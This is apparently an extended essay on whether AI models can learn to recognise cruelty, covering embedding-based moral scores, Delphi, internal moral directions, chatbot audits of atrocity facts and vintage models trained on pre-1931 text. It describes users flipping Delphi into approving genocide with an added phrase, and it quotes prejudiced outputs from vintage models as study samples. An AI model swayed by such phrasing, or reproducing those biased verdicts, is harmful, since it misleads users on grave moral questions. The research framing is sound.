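In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), the philosopher John McDowell imagined an outsider who watches a community use a word of this kind. The outsider does not share the concerns behind the word and does not even try to make sense of them. McDowell doubted that such a person could always work out which new acts the community would apply the word to. He was not thinking about machines. His target was non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes instead of stating facts. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling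 The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs the reasoning in four premises:

1. People apply some moral concepts correctly or incorrectly, and are not just letting off steam.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, any concept that people apply in this way picks out a kind of thing that is there anyway, whatever anybody values.
3. If a concept picks out such a kind, the outsider could in principle learn which things it covers.
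4. For at least one of these moral concepts, the outsider could not learn this.

The last two premises imply that at least one of these concepts picks out no such kind. By the second premise, a non-cognitivist would then have to say that people do not really apply that concept correctly or incorrectly. That contradicts the first premise, so non-cognitivism is false.

The fourth premise is the one that matters for a language model. If it holds for "cruel", and the model is an outsider in McDowell's sense, then no amount of text will teach the model to recognise cruelty reliably in unfamiliar cases.

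R. M. Hare, a leading non-cognitivist, thought the premise was plainly false. He imagined a hard-bitten person who doesn't value kindness but can see which qualities other people call kind. This person can still predict that others will call a newcomer kind, even if the newcomer's qualities are slightly different. Blomberg thinks this begs the question, because Hare assumes that kind people already share some describable quality from which to extrapolate. Hare also attacked a stronger claim than McDowell made. McDowell allowed that the outsider need not share the community's admiration. Bernard Williams agreed that an observer could anticipate a word's use without sharing the values it expresses, provided he grasped its point in imagination. Blomberg fairly objects that nobody has explained how grasping the point differs from accepting it.

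Simon Blackburn, another non-cognitivist, accepts that some concepts, such as "funny", "gross" and "divine", have no pattern that an outsider could find. But he thinks that "cruel" and "courageous" do have one, and he expects the same of most moral words, because a word with a pattern is easier to teach. On this view, McDowell could be right about humour but still be wrong about cruelty.

Jonathan Dancy made the reply most relevant to machines in 1998, when he argued that a neural network, which learns from examples without being given a rule, shows that a learner could at least possibly master a concept whose cases share no describable pattern. Language models use the word "game" well, for example, although nobody has managed to say what all games have in common. Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. This means that some function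 maps complete descriptions of acts to moral verdicts, although it may be too complicated to write down. It remains uncertain whether a learner can pick up that function from a limited number of examples.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, raise this last point against language models. They draw on the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. That person's sums fit both ordinary addition and "quaddition", which matches addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 for everything else. Similarly, a learner whose examples of cruelty all come from families and playgrounds could have learned either "cruel" or "cruel unless the state ordered it". Barman and colleagues conclude that high scores on a fixed set of cases do not establish that a model has grasped a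 concept, and that testers should check whether it can apply the rule in a wider domain. This is good advice, but it does not prove that machines must fail, since children also learn from a limited number of examples. Blomberg points out that the same problem undermines McDowell's third premise, because an outsider might go wrong even with a word for an ordinary natural kind.

Suppose a model correctly applies "cruel" to acts unlike any in its training text. Anyone who believed that only a learner who cares about victims could do this would have to give up that belief or accept that the model cares. McDowell could avoid this choice more easily, because a language model is not quite the outsider he describes. It was trained on complaints, apologies and quarrels in which members of the community explain to each other why something was cruel. A closer match would be a system given only descriptions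 of movements, injuries and temperatures, and a list of which ones the community called cruel.

Learning to recognise cruelty from text would not show that a model treats cruelty as a reason for anything. In *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979), a kind person is reliably sensitive to what a situation requires, and that requirement is their reason for acting. McDowell contrasts this with the courage of a lioness defending her cubs, which we call courage only by courtesy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a chatbot's good answers about moral scenarios do not show that it has any understanding or concern.

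### Moral scores from text embeddings

In 2019 Sophie Jentzsch, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt tried to extract moral judgments directly from text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a word or sentence, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They called the system the Moral Choice Machine. In *The Moral Choice Machine* (2020), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues extended it from single verbs to phrases such as "kill time".

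The system puts an action into a question and measures whether the question lies closer to a "yes" answer or a "no" answer:

bias(q, a, b) = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

Here q, a and b are the embeddings of the question, the "yes" answer and the "no" answer. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive result means the question lies closer to "yes".

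As an invented example, suppose each embedding has only two entries. "Yes, you should" is (4, 3) and "No, you should not" is (3, 4). "Should I kill people?" is (0, 5) and "Should I kill time?" is (5, 0). All four have length 5, so each cosine is the sum of the products divided by 25. For killing people, the cosine with "yes" is (4×0 + 3×5)/25 = 0.6 and the cosine with "no" is (3×0 + 4×5)/25 = 0.8. Subtracting the second from the first gives a score of −0.2. For killing time, the two cosines are swapped, so the score is +0.2. The real embeddings had 512 entries, and the system averaged the result over ten forms of question, such as "Is it okay to…?" and "May I…?".

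The actual scores were much smaller but had the right signs, at 0.009 for "kill time" and −0.047 for "kill people". Nobody had told the network that either was right or wrong. Across 100 verbs, the scores correlated at 0.73 with a simpler measure of whether each verb is associated with pleasant or unpleasant words. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the team had picked the most pleasant and most unpleasant verbs.

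Some of the other scores were odd. "Pursue the truth" got −0.049, slightly worse than killing people, and "torture prisoners" got 0.003, slightly better than going to school. The team also found that adding pleasant adjectives could turn a negative score positive. "Harm people" scored −0.058, but "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored +0.019. In the invented example, pleasant words would move the question from (0, 5) towards (5, 5), where the score is zero. A human reader would think the victims' niceness made the harm worse, if it made any difference. The system was measuring how pleasant the whole sentence was, which usually matches how acceptable the act is, but not when the sentence describes harming people in pleasant terms.

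Schramowski and colleagues then retrained the network on different collections of text to see whether the scores changed. They used books from 1510 onwards, three sets of Reuters news, and a combination of four religious texts and the constitutions of 193 countries. In the news of 1987 and 1996–97, becoming a good parent was among the three highest-scoring actions. In the 2008–09 news, the top three were killing time, going to work and going to school. "Kill people" ranked 122nd in nineteenth-century books, close to the bottom, but 67th in the religious and constitutional texts.

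The experiment shows that changing the text changes the scores, but it is weak evidence of how morals changed through history, including what people in 1600 thought of torture. In the oldest books, "torture my friend" had the third-highest score. In the religious and constitutional texts, "travel to Germany" came second, although the phrase does not occur in them. The network had also learned from modern web text before it saw any of these collections, so none of the scores reflects only the period of its collection. Models trained only on old text avoid that problem.

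The team's next method worked better. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, took the language model BERT and put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions. They then looked for the direction along which the embeddings of these questions differed most, and called it the moral direction, m. The score of any new phrase with embedding u is how far it lies along that direction:

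score(u, m) = u · m

If m were (0.6, 0.8), a phrase at (3, 4) would score 5 and a phrase at (−3, −4) would score −5. The team divided all scores by the largest one, so they ran from −1 to 1. They then asked 29 students and 234 people online the same questions, and scored each question 1 if everyone answered yes and −1 if everyone answered no.

| Phrase | Score in 2020 | Score in 2021 | Students | Online participants |
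|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greet my friend | 0.036 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Kill time | 0.009 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Eat meat | −0.049 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Harm animals | −0.055 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Kill people | −0.047 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

(The 2020 scores are on a different scale. The −0.8 in the last row means that about one in ten online participants answered yes to killing people, which may just reflect careless clicking.)

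Across all the questions, the correlation between BERT's scores and human answers was 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online group. In a separate test, the method picked the more acceptable of two sentences 84% of the time, with pairs such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. But when the team replaced their chosen verbs with random ones, the correlation was moderate at best and sometimes absent. BERT had learned enough from text to tell the cases apart, but people with moral views of their own had to choose the verbs that revealed this. Schramowski and colleagues deny that their work shows such systems understand morality, and they advise against using the scores as moral guidance.

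### Delphi and the happy genocide

Delphi learned from explicit verdicts instead of loose associations. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put it online in October 2021, the same month as the preprint *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Its builders further trained a language model that already had some training in common sense, using a huge collection of human verdicts called the Commonsense Norm Bank. When a user typed in a situation, Delphi replied with a short verdict such as "it's rude".

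Delphi was good at adjusting its verdicts when a detail changed the case. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save a child was okay, and killing a bear to please a child was wrong. A system that merely added up pleasant words would probably have approved of the last. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matched the human verdict on 92.8% of situations held back from training, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a much larger general model from 2023. Delphi had the advantage of training on over a million verdicts in the same style, and today's models are far more capable than GPT-4.

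The public soon found cases that the Norm Bank had not prepared Delphi for. GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* reported that Delphi at first answered correctly that genocide was wrong, but called it okay once users added "if it makes everybody happy". IFLScience's *Ethical AI Trained to Offer Moral Advice*, citing the news site Vox, quoted the question as "should I commit genocide if it makes everybody happy?" and Delphi's answer as "you should". A news report archived by the AI Incident Database found that Delphi would approve almost any immoral act if a similar phrase was added. Delphi also judged "making pancakes" rude when users added "without apologizing". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes Delphi approving of $15 million for one's children's Christmas presents but objecting to $15 billion.

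A person who hears the genocide question notices that "everybody" includes the people being killed, so the condition cannot be met. Delphi's answer did not reflect this, although its answer about the bear was correct. Barman and colleagues describe the probable reason in general terms. The Norm Bank was about roommates, funerals and phone calls, where doing something that makes everybody happy is usually fine. A rule to that effect fits nearly all of those cases but gives a monstrous answer about genocide. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs such as "mass genocide for greater good" were under-represented in the training data.

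Delphi's developers tried two repairs. First, they collected over 78,000 queries from the public website, asked people to judge them, and trained Delphi on the results. Second, they brought back rules, much as Wallach and Allen had recommended for machine ethics years earlier. The program splits a sentence into parts and gets a verdict on each, so that "mass genocide" comes out negative and "achieve a greater good" positive. It adds verdicts from ten general principles, including one against killing. Then it looks for the combination of verdicts that violates the fewest logical constraints, such as that two paraphrases of the same act must get the same answer. The result on the genocide question was negative. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on deliberately difficult questions and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

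Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on human rights. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration with 213 groups of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people or people from regions in conflict. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the figure to 0.2%. Most of the disagreements therefore seem to have occurred because Delphi treated moral claims as descriptions of the world, which are often false. This confusion would be serious in a system processing records of atrocity, because many of the people in them had lost their rights to their own governments.

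*Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) describes ethical sensitivity as a robust and reliable capacity to detect morally relevant features and respond to them appropriately. Delphi was fairly reliable on ordinary conduct but not robust. Its 92.8% score measures agreement with the annotators, who were mostly educated white Americans, so it measures recognition only where those annotators were right. If the generals who listened to Himmler at Posen had supplied the Norm Bank's judgements, a system trained on them could have scored just as well.

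### Moral directions inside newer models

Researchers can now look for moral distinctions inside general-purpose models instead of building a special system. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports a search of seven open models with up to 70 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. The researchers used a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They gave the models short scenarios, each about one kind, and recorded the internal activity at the last word. They then subtracted the average activity for the other scenarios from the average for the care scenarios to get a "care direction", and found directions for the remaining four kinds in the same way.

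To test whether these directions applied beyond the scenarios, the team gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, but withheld the labels. The models' internal activity separated the posts in a way that agreed with the human labels. This structure was already present after pretraining, and post-training altered parts of it. When the team added a direction to a model's activity while it was answering, its moral judgments shifted as predicted, so the direction influenced the judgments rather than only correlating with them.

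This is better evidence than a correlation, and it makes it hard to argue that models only rearrange moral phrases. It fits less neatly with Liga and colleagues' finding that small open models use much the same components for theft, bad manners and carelessness. The two results can both be true, because shared components can still carry several distinguishable signals. Liga and colleagues also found that many supposedly moral features were responding to the word "morally", which is a risk whenever this method is used.

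The Reddit labels record which moral concern a post expresses, but the writer can be badly mistaken about what that concern requires. Himmler's speech at Posen, for example, is full of appeals to loyalty and decency. A model that detects concern for loyalty should detect it there. Neither the labels nor the directions test whether the model can also recognise that this loyalty served murder.

### Wrong facts and uneven verdicts

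Recognising a massacre as cruel requires some knowledge of what happened and a grasp of what cruelty is. A chatbot can therefore get the facts wrong, or it can judge the same facts differently on different occasions. The September 2023 audit of chatbots by Makhortykh and colleagues is useful because it scored these two failures separately. Coders compared each of 666 responses with a baseline drawn from Western and Ukrainian historians, and also noted whether the response contained moral language.

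The chatbots often got facts wrong, and even the best combination of chatbot and language fully matched the baseline only about half the time. They did best on general questions about the Holocaust, where about 70% of Bard's and ChatGPT's answers in English were accurate. Accuracy was lower for less famous events such as the 1941 pogrom in Lviv. ChatGPT gave no fully correct answers when asked in Ukrainian about atrocities against Ukrainians. More than half of Bard's responses contained invented material, sometimes including quotations from made-up witnesses.

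Some of these errors would change a reader's verdict even though nobody's moral judgment was at fault. Bard generated the false claims that Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader who collaborated with the Nazis for a time, had personally rejected Nazi ideas, and that the Lviv pogrom was the only occasion on which Ukrainians took part in killing Jews. Anyone who believed these claims would judge Bandera and other collaborators too kindly, however well they understood cruelty. Other errors hardly affect the verdict. ChatGPT's estimate of between 30,000 and 60,000 dead at Babyn Yar is far too vague, but the massacre is equally monstrous at either end of that range. Ulloa and colleagues' 2025 audit of atrocity denial also mostly tested facts.

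The uneven use of moral language is harder to interpret. ChatGPT moralised in more than half of its English and Russian answers, and Bing Chat in only 20 to 25% of its answers, although both ran on versions of OpenAI's GPT. On most topics, ChatGPT moralised in roughly half of its answers. When it moralised about Ukrainians, it sometimes stressed that most of them had not taken part in Nazi crimes, while Bard sometimes used moral language to condemn those who had. The two judgments are compatible, but each on its own would give readers a different impression of who was to blame.

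Makhortykh and colleagues counted an answer as moralising if it used a word like "horrific", urged people to remember, or spoke of a "dark chapter". Many good historians do none of these things. They may give only the date, the place and the number of children shot, which is no sign that they thought the shooting acceptable. The audit therefore shows that the chatbots' style was inconsistent, but not whether they were inconsistent in recognising cruelty. To find out, researchers would have to ask the chatbots directly whether each massacre was wrong, in every language, and repeat each question enough times to rule out chance.

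Inconsistent style can still do harm. If a chatbot calls the killing of one people a horrific tragedy and lists the killing of another without comment, its users may wrongly conclude that some victims matter more than others. Makhortykh and colleagues worry about this, and about the opposite practice of attaching the same stock moral to every atrocity. They suggest that chatbots should decline questions they lack the information to answer and follow an agreed standard for framing moral judgments.

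Both kinds of failure have persisted beyond the chatbots of 2023. In the 2026 tests by Ortu and colleagues, models sometimes failed to support the facts even when nobody had asked for a revisionist account. As for verdicts, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites findings that the values models express can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, and that their moral responses can be inconsistent from one case to the next.

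### Learning from stories and from conduct

People also show what they value in the stories they tell. In 2016 Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of Georgia Tech proposed using stories to teach values to machines. Their example is a robot that has to fetch a prescription from a pharmacy. If it is rewarded only for getting the medicine quickly, the best plan is to grab it and run. So Riedl and Harrison had a program work out the usual order of events from simple stories people had written about such a trip. A simulated robot was then rewarded for each step that fitted the stories and penalised for steps that did not, and it learned to wait in line and pay.

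This works for pharmacies because the usual way to behave there is also a decent one. The accounts of Józefów also have a usual sequence, from the speech at daybreak to the walk into the forest, and most of the men followed it. A learner that rewarded whatever most of the characters did would learn to take part in the shooting. To learn the right thing from those accounts, it would have to notice how the narrators felt about each step and judge which narrators to trust.

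Learning from conduct runs into a similar problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, a program observes what someone does and infers which aims would make that behaviour sensible. A policeman who shoots people all day might hate his victims or dread looking weak in front of his friends, and his behaviour could look the same either way. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner cannot use behaviour alone to separate what people want from how badly they pursue it, even if the learner prefers simple explanations. This is close to a mathematical version of the dispute between Browning and Goldhagen. Historians at least had further evidence from the interrogations and from men who deliberately fired past their victims.

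Even if a machine inferred a killer's aims perfectly, the aims it learned would still be a killer's. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences in general could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. Russell answers this sort of worry in *Human Compatible* (2019) by saying that a machine can learn what people want without coming to want it, just as criminologists study criminals without becoming criminals. He imagines an official who takes bribes to pay for his children's education. A machine that studied this official would learn how much he cares about his children's future, and could look for ways to help him without harming anyone else.

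The reply works well for the policeman who wanted his comrades' respect, since he could earn it in other ways, but not for Himmler, who wanted the deaths themselves. Russell turns for such cases to the economist John Harsanyi, who thought that goodwill towards one person could never oblige anybody to help that person hurt another. On Harsanyi's view, the machine should give no weight to a wish for other people's suffering. This seems right, but somebody would have to build that rule into the machine, because it would not have learned it from people's conduct.

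Russell's comparison also fits the machine he has in mind better than it fits a language model. His design separates the machine's estimate of what people want from its own objective, which its builders have fixed. A language model uses the same network to predict the next line of a deportation order and to write it, and only post-training makes it less likely to write it when asked. Developers could try to avoid this problem by keeping the killers' papers out of the training text, but a model that had never learned how such people write would be worse at recognising an order to kill phrased as an order to "resettle".

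## Models trained only on older texts

Vintage models are trained only on text from before a cutoff date. If the text stops at the end of 1930, it contains no deportation orders for Treblinka, no memoirs of Auschwitz and no Nuremberg verdicts. Comparing such a model's moral judgments with a modern model's might show what such records of atrocity add to everything else a model learns.

Asking a modern chatbot to pretend that it is 1930 does not work. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out in *History LLMs* that a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot un-know the Holocaust, and no prompt can remove that knowledge from a modern model either. Period style is also hard to imitate. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave a modern model examples of period prose, and its output still did not match the period. Further training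 on old prose made the output good enough to fool an automated judge, but human readers could still tell the difference. Retraining a modern network on old books, as in the Moral Choice Machine study, has the same weakness, so the model has to be trained from scratch.

### Four vintage models

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a model, talkie-1930, on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions published by the end of 1930. They chose that cutoff because American copyright has expired on everything published by then. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from today's web. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but its lead shrank by about half when the team removed questions that made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number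 tasks.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on text up to 1913. Almost 98% of that text comes from books in Harvard's library, and the rest includes parliamentary debates and trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Ranke-4B, by Göttlich and colleagues, is a family of models with different end dates, which daily.dev lists. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes the smallest of the four projects, three models trained on Polish print from 1800 to 1918, most of it periodicals.

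| Model | Parameters (numbers adjusted in training) | Tokens (words or pieces of words) in the collection | Text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion, English | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion, English | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 47 to 349 million | 6.7 billion, Polish | 1918 |

Ranke-4B's training cutoffs fall both before and after the Holocaust. Text up to 1946 can include newspaper reports from the liberated camps and the Nuremberg trial, though most memoirs and nearly all historical research came later.

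### What they produce on moral questions

The most systematic set of moral answers comes from *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026). The team turned twelve questions from old Gallup polls and the General Social Survey, an American opinion survey, into unfinished sentences that called for a verdict. The topics were contraception, abortion, euthanasia, the death penalty, spanking, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high office, police permits for guns, whether an openly homosexual person may teach, and a wife taking paid work although her husband earns enough for both of them. The team drew 25 completions per sentence from each of two models, talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. For each model and sentence, they generally kept one completion that took the model's most frequent side.

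Talkie completed the sentence on the death penalty with "justifiable", giving the reason that murder is so dreadful that no punishment could be too severe. It also described spanking a child as justifiable, "because it prevents him from doing worse", and marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". The two models gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve items.

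That figure is weak evidence of how far apart they are in general. The team wanted contested topics, and GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trial completions, so they made it choose. The answers also don't establish what people thought in 1930. No polls on these topics exist from that year, so the team compared talkie's answers with the oldest Gallup results available, which date from 1936 to 1969. The two agreed on five of eight items.

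None of the twelve items is about an atrocity, and many people in 1930 held all of talkie's opinions and would still have condemned a massacre. The study's free conversations are more revealing, because participants often asked talkie whether the races or the sexes were equal. Some pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups by another standard. A model that has learned a principle together with its customary exceptions will seem morally sound until it has to judge an atrocity whose victims belong to an excepted group.

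The study's main result is about what its participants believed about the past. Each of the 240 participants, who were from Britain and the United States, talked with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and tried to predict its moral answers. Beforehand, they tended to think that people a hundred years ago had cared more about being kind and honest than people do today. Talking with talkie lowered their average rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while talking with GPT-5.5 lowered it only from 5.54 to 5.39. The ratings do not measure the morality of talkie or of anyone in 1930.

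The Polish models produced uglier material. Kocur gave them the opening words "The Jewish question in Galicia", a stock phrase of the period. The 107-million-parameter model continued with a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The 349-million-parameter model imitated a population study with invented statistics. Its text put 700,000 foreign Jews in the province and, three lines later, gave an earlier total of 82,000 Jews. The prompt names the topic, so these samples show only that the models can continue such writing, which any model that predicts that press well would have to do.

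Kocur therefore also tried openings that mentioned no group. Of the larger model's 2,577 continuations, 320 mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of those and judged three to be prejudiced. Five modern language models then judged a slightly earlier version of the set, and the share of passages in which they found prejudice ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%. One of the five used a slightly older wording of the criterion, but the change in wording shifted no judge's rate by more than 1.7 percentage points.

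Few of these models' answers about slavery and empire have been published, and only a few brief ones about the Nazis. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on historical events, school science and the meanings of words, and report nothing on morals. According to highload.tech's *Вінтажний чат-бот*, talkie described the Nazis as an antisemitic, authoritarian party and named their leader as Hermann Josef von Hitler, born in 1870. The Decoder reports that it called a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Many newspaper readers in 1930 also knew that the party was antisemitic and authoritarian, and expected no war.

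### Atrocities in print before 1931

The training data for vintage models probably includes both records of atrocity and defenses of it. The English books published before 1931 include Frederick Douglass's account of his own enslavement and treatises that defended slavery from scripture. Roger Casement's 1904 report describes villagers in the Congo Free State whose hands soldiers had cut off. In 1907 an anonymous pamphlet defended King Leopold's rule there against Mark Twain. In 1916 the British government published a large collection of testimony on the killing of the Armenians, and C. F. Dixon-Johnson published a book arguing that such reports were grossly exaggerated. Levine and colleagues do not list the titles in talkie's training data, but these works have long been out of copyright, and a collection of that size probably includes at least some of them.

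TypewriterLM's training text ends before the Armenian genocide of 1915, but it could include reports of the massacres of Armenians in the 1890s. Its parliamentary debates go back to 1802, when some members were still defending the slave trade in the House, five years before Britain abolished it.

A vintage model has a good deal of text from which to learn what mass murder is, but it is much less clear whether it could apply this to crimes committed after its text ends. Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer, did something similar with much the same record. As a student, he was troubled that a German court could try an Armenian for shooting Talaat Pasha, the main organiser of the Armenian genocide, while no international court could have tried Talaat. In 1933 Lemkin proposed making it an international crime to set out to destroy a racial, religious or social group, eight years before Babyn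 Yar and eleven before he published the word "genocide". The books he had contained the lesson, though he could also draw on having grown up in a region where pogroms happened.

Some older texts are quite specific. Henry Morgenthau, the American ambassador in Constantinople, wrote in 1918 that the officials who ordered the deportation of the Armenians knew they were ordering their deaths. A model that had learned this could be suspicious of a 1942 order to "resettle" a ghetto. But in nineteenth-century books, Jews leaving the ghetto usually means emancipation, so a model trained only on older texts might mistake the order for good news.

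The Polish models often go wrong in this way. When Kocur prompted the largest of them about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it gave the year 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated the heaviest fighting of the 1944 Warsaw Uprising to 1830–31, the time of an earlier Warsaw uprising. Because these are mistakes about facts, a fair test of a vintage model's moral judgment would have to leave out the names of such events and describe plainly who did what to whom.

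Even then the model might have learned the wrong rule. Barman and colleagues worry about rules that fit every known case and fail on the next one, and "cruel, unless a civilised government does it to savages" fits much of what was printed in the age of empire. English writers denounced Leopold's agents and the Ottoman gendarmes more readily than their own colonial wars. A tester could describe the same massacre twice, changing only whether the troops were Ottoman or British. If the model condemned only the Ottoman massacre, it would have learned which perpetrators English writers tended to condemn.

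There is modest evidence that vintage models can go beyond their text. Levine and colleagues showed talkie some short programs in Python, a programming language that appeared sixty years after its cutoff. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were one-liners or small edits of the examples, which is far from general programming ability. Still, recognizing that a massacre is just as wrong when the killers and victims change places may not be much harder than reversing a cipher, provided the model has not also learned a reason to treat the two groups differently.

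### Other differences between old and new models

If a modern chatbot made better moral judgments about a set of massacres than talkie did, its training on records of the Holocaust would be only one of many possible explanations.

Leaked later text could also hide a real effect. An earlier, smaller version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his legislation. The released model has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and the documents that supplied it may well have mentioned the camps. A first version of TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to the journal of the US House of Representatives. The filter used the date the series began, 1789, and so let later volumes through.

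They also tested several vintage models on events from after their cutoffs. By a lenient standard, the chat version of talkie showed real knowledge of only 0.9% of these events, but it knew only 53% of the events from before its cutoff. Its training text may therefore contain leaked facts that don't show up in its answers. Luo and colleagues add that later social values could leak in too. These would be harder to find than a date, because someone would have to prompt the model for particular opinions and decide which decade they came from.

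Post-training introduces modern influences more directly. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie to converse using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. Then Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, rated talkie's answers, and training made talkie more likely to produce answers like the higher-rated ones. A final round of training used conversations between talkie and another Claude model. After this process, the smaller talkie model wrote listicles, which people were not writing in 1930. A modern judge could presumably influence talkie's attitude to massacre in the same way. Levine and colleagues acknowledge the problem and hope to use vintage models as judges in future.

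Anyone comparing moral judgments should therefore use the versions that have only been pretrained. Yakura and colleagues describe their talkie as instruction-tuned in one appendix and as having no instruction tuning in another, so it is hard to know how much of this affects their twelve answers. TypewriterLM's makers were stricter, accepting an answer as training material only if all its words came from an old source passage or a short list of words like "the" and "this". Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, but people reviewed those by hand.

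Small size and poor scans make vintage models worse at everything, including morality. GPT-5.5 is far more capable than talkie, so a contrast between them partly reflects capability. Comparing talkie with its modern twin removes the difference in size but not in text quality. Software had to transcribe every page of the older texts from scans, and it often produced gibberish. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on such text reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation, and simple cleaning raised that to 70%. Newer AI transcription makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts, which is worse than gibberish when a model is supposed to learn only from older texts.

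A model trained on older texts also reflects who got into print. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian describes testing talkie before its release. When asked 70 times for its profession, age and home, talkie nearly always answered as a man, often in London, and typically as a physician, a journalist or a gentleman. When asked 100 times what year it was, it gave answers with a median of about 1860. In one reply, James Buchanan was president and Abraham Lincoln was expected to succeed him. In 1860 slavery was legal in fifteen American states and respectable people defended it in print, so talkie's answers about slavery may depend on which decade the question's wording suggests.

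The Congolese villagers in Casement's report published nothing, but he wrote down what they told him. Holocaust survivors wrote thousands of memoirs. If a modern model judges atrocities better than one trained only on older texts, that could be because its training text includes so many long accounts by victims, in which case the record itself improved its judgment. It could also be because web pages contain fewer garbled words than the older texts do.

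*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared talkie with its twin, though not on morals. It tested whether models could identify the missing words or sentences in texts from 1831 to 1930, and talkie got 39.5% right against the twin's 18.2%. Testing the same pair on moral cases would be easy and worthwhile, but it would not isolate the effect of the atrocity record, because the twin's training text also covers decolonisation, the civil rights movement, feminism and ninety years of ordinary argument about how to treat people.

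### An experiment that would isolate the record

Removing the Holocaust from a modern training collection is nearly impossible, since it appears in novels, film reviews, law and everyday insults. It would be easier to start with a model trained only on older texts and add later ones. Researchers could take the version of talkie from before post-training, remove any later text that leaked into its training data, retrain it, and then make three copies. Each copy would get the same amount of further pretraining on text from the same later decades. The first would be trained on records of atrocities since 1933, including orders, testimony, verdicts and histories. The second would be trained on the same kinds of writing about other subjects, such as records of fraud trials, memoirs of illness and histories of trade. The third would be trained only on what the perpetrators wrote.

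All three copies would then judge massacres in invented countries, described fully and in language that a reader in 1930 would understand. The test would also include ordinary wrongs, such as cheating a blind customer, and harmless lookalikes, such as an evacuation before a flood, so that a model could not score well by condemning everything. The researchers would vary the wording, swap the roles of the killers and victims, and train each copy several times to allow for chance. Because Kocur's five AI judges disagreed so widely, people would have to score the answers, without knowing which copy wrote them. The scorers would also need their own standard of right and wrong because, as the argument from Hume suggests, the documents may not supply one.

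With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| Further training text | Judgments correct on invented atrocities | Judgments correct on ordinary wrongs |
|---|---|---|
| Atrocity record | 80% | 75% |
| Other subjects | 65% | 73% |
| Perpetrators' papers only | 60% | 72% |

The atrocity record raises the first score by 15 points over the text on other subjects, and the second by 2. The effect specific to atrocities is the difference between these gains:

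(80 − 65) − (75 − 73) = 13 points

If both scores had risen by 15 points, the model would have learned something more general from the record, perhaps only the vocabulary of condemnation. For the perpetrators' papers, the same calculation gives (60 − 65) − (72 − 73) = −4, which would mean that documents about atrocity do some harm when nobody in them objects.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Yakura and colleagues propose a related one, which they have not run. They would continue training one 1930 model towards 1950 in two versions, with and without the Second World War, and let people question both to study how those people respond. They also identify the main practical difficulty. Nearly all text from those years refers to the war, so someone would have to construct the war-free collection instead of filtering existing text. The second copy in the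 design above has the same problem, although it needs to avoid only atrocities, and a text such as a history of the wool trade can mention the war without mentioning them.

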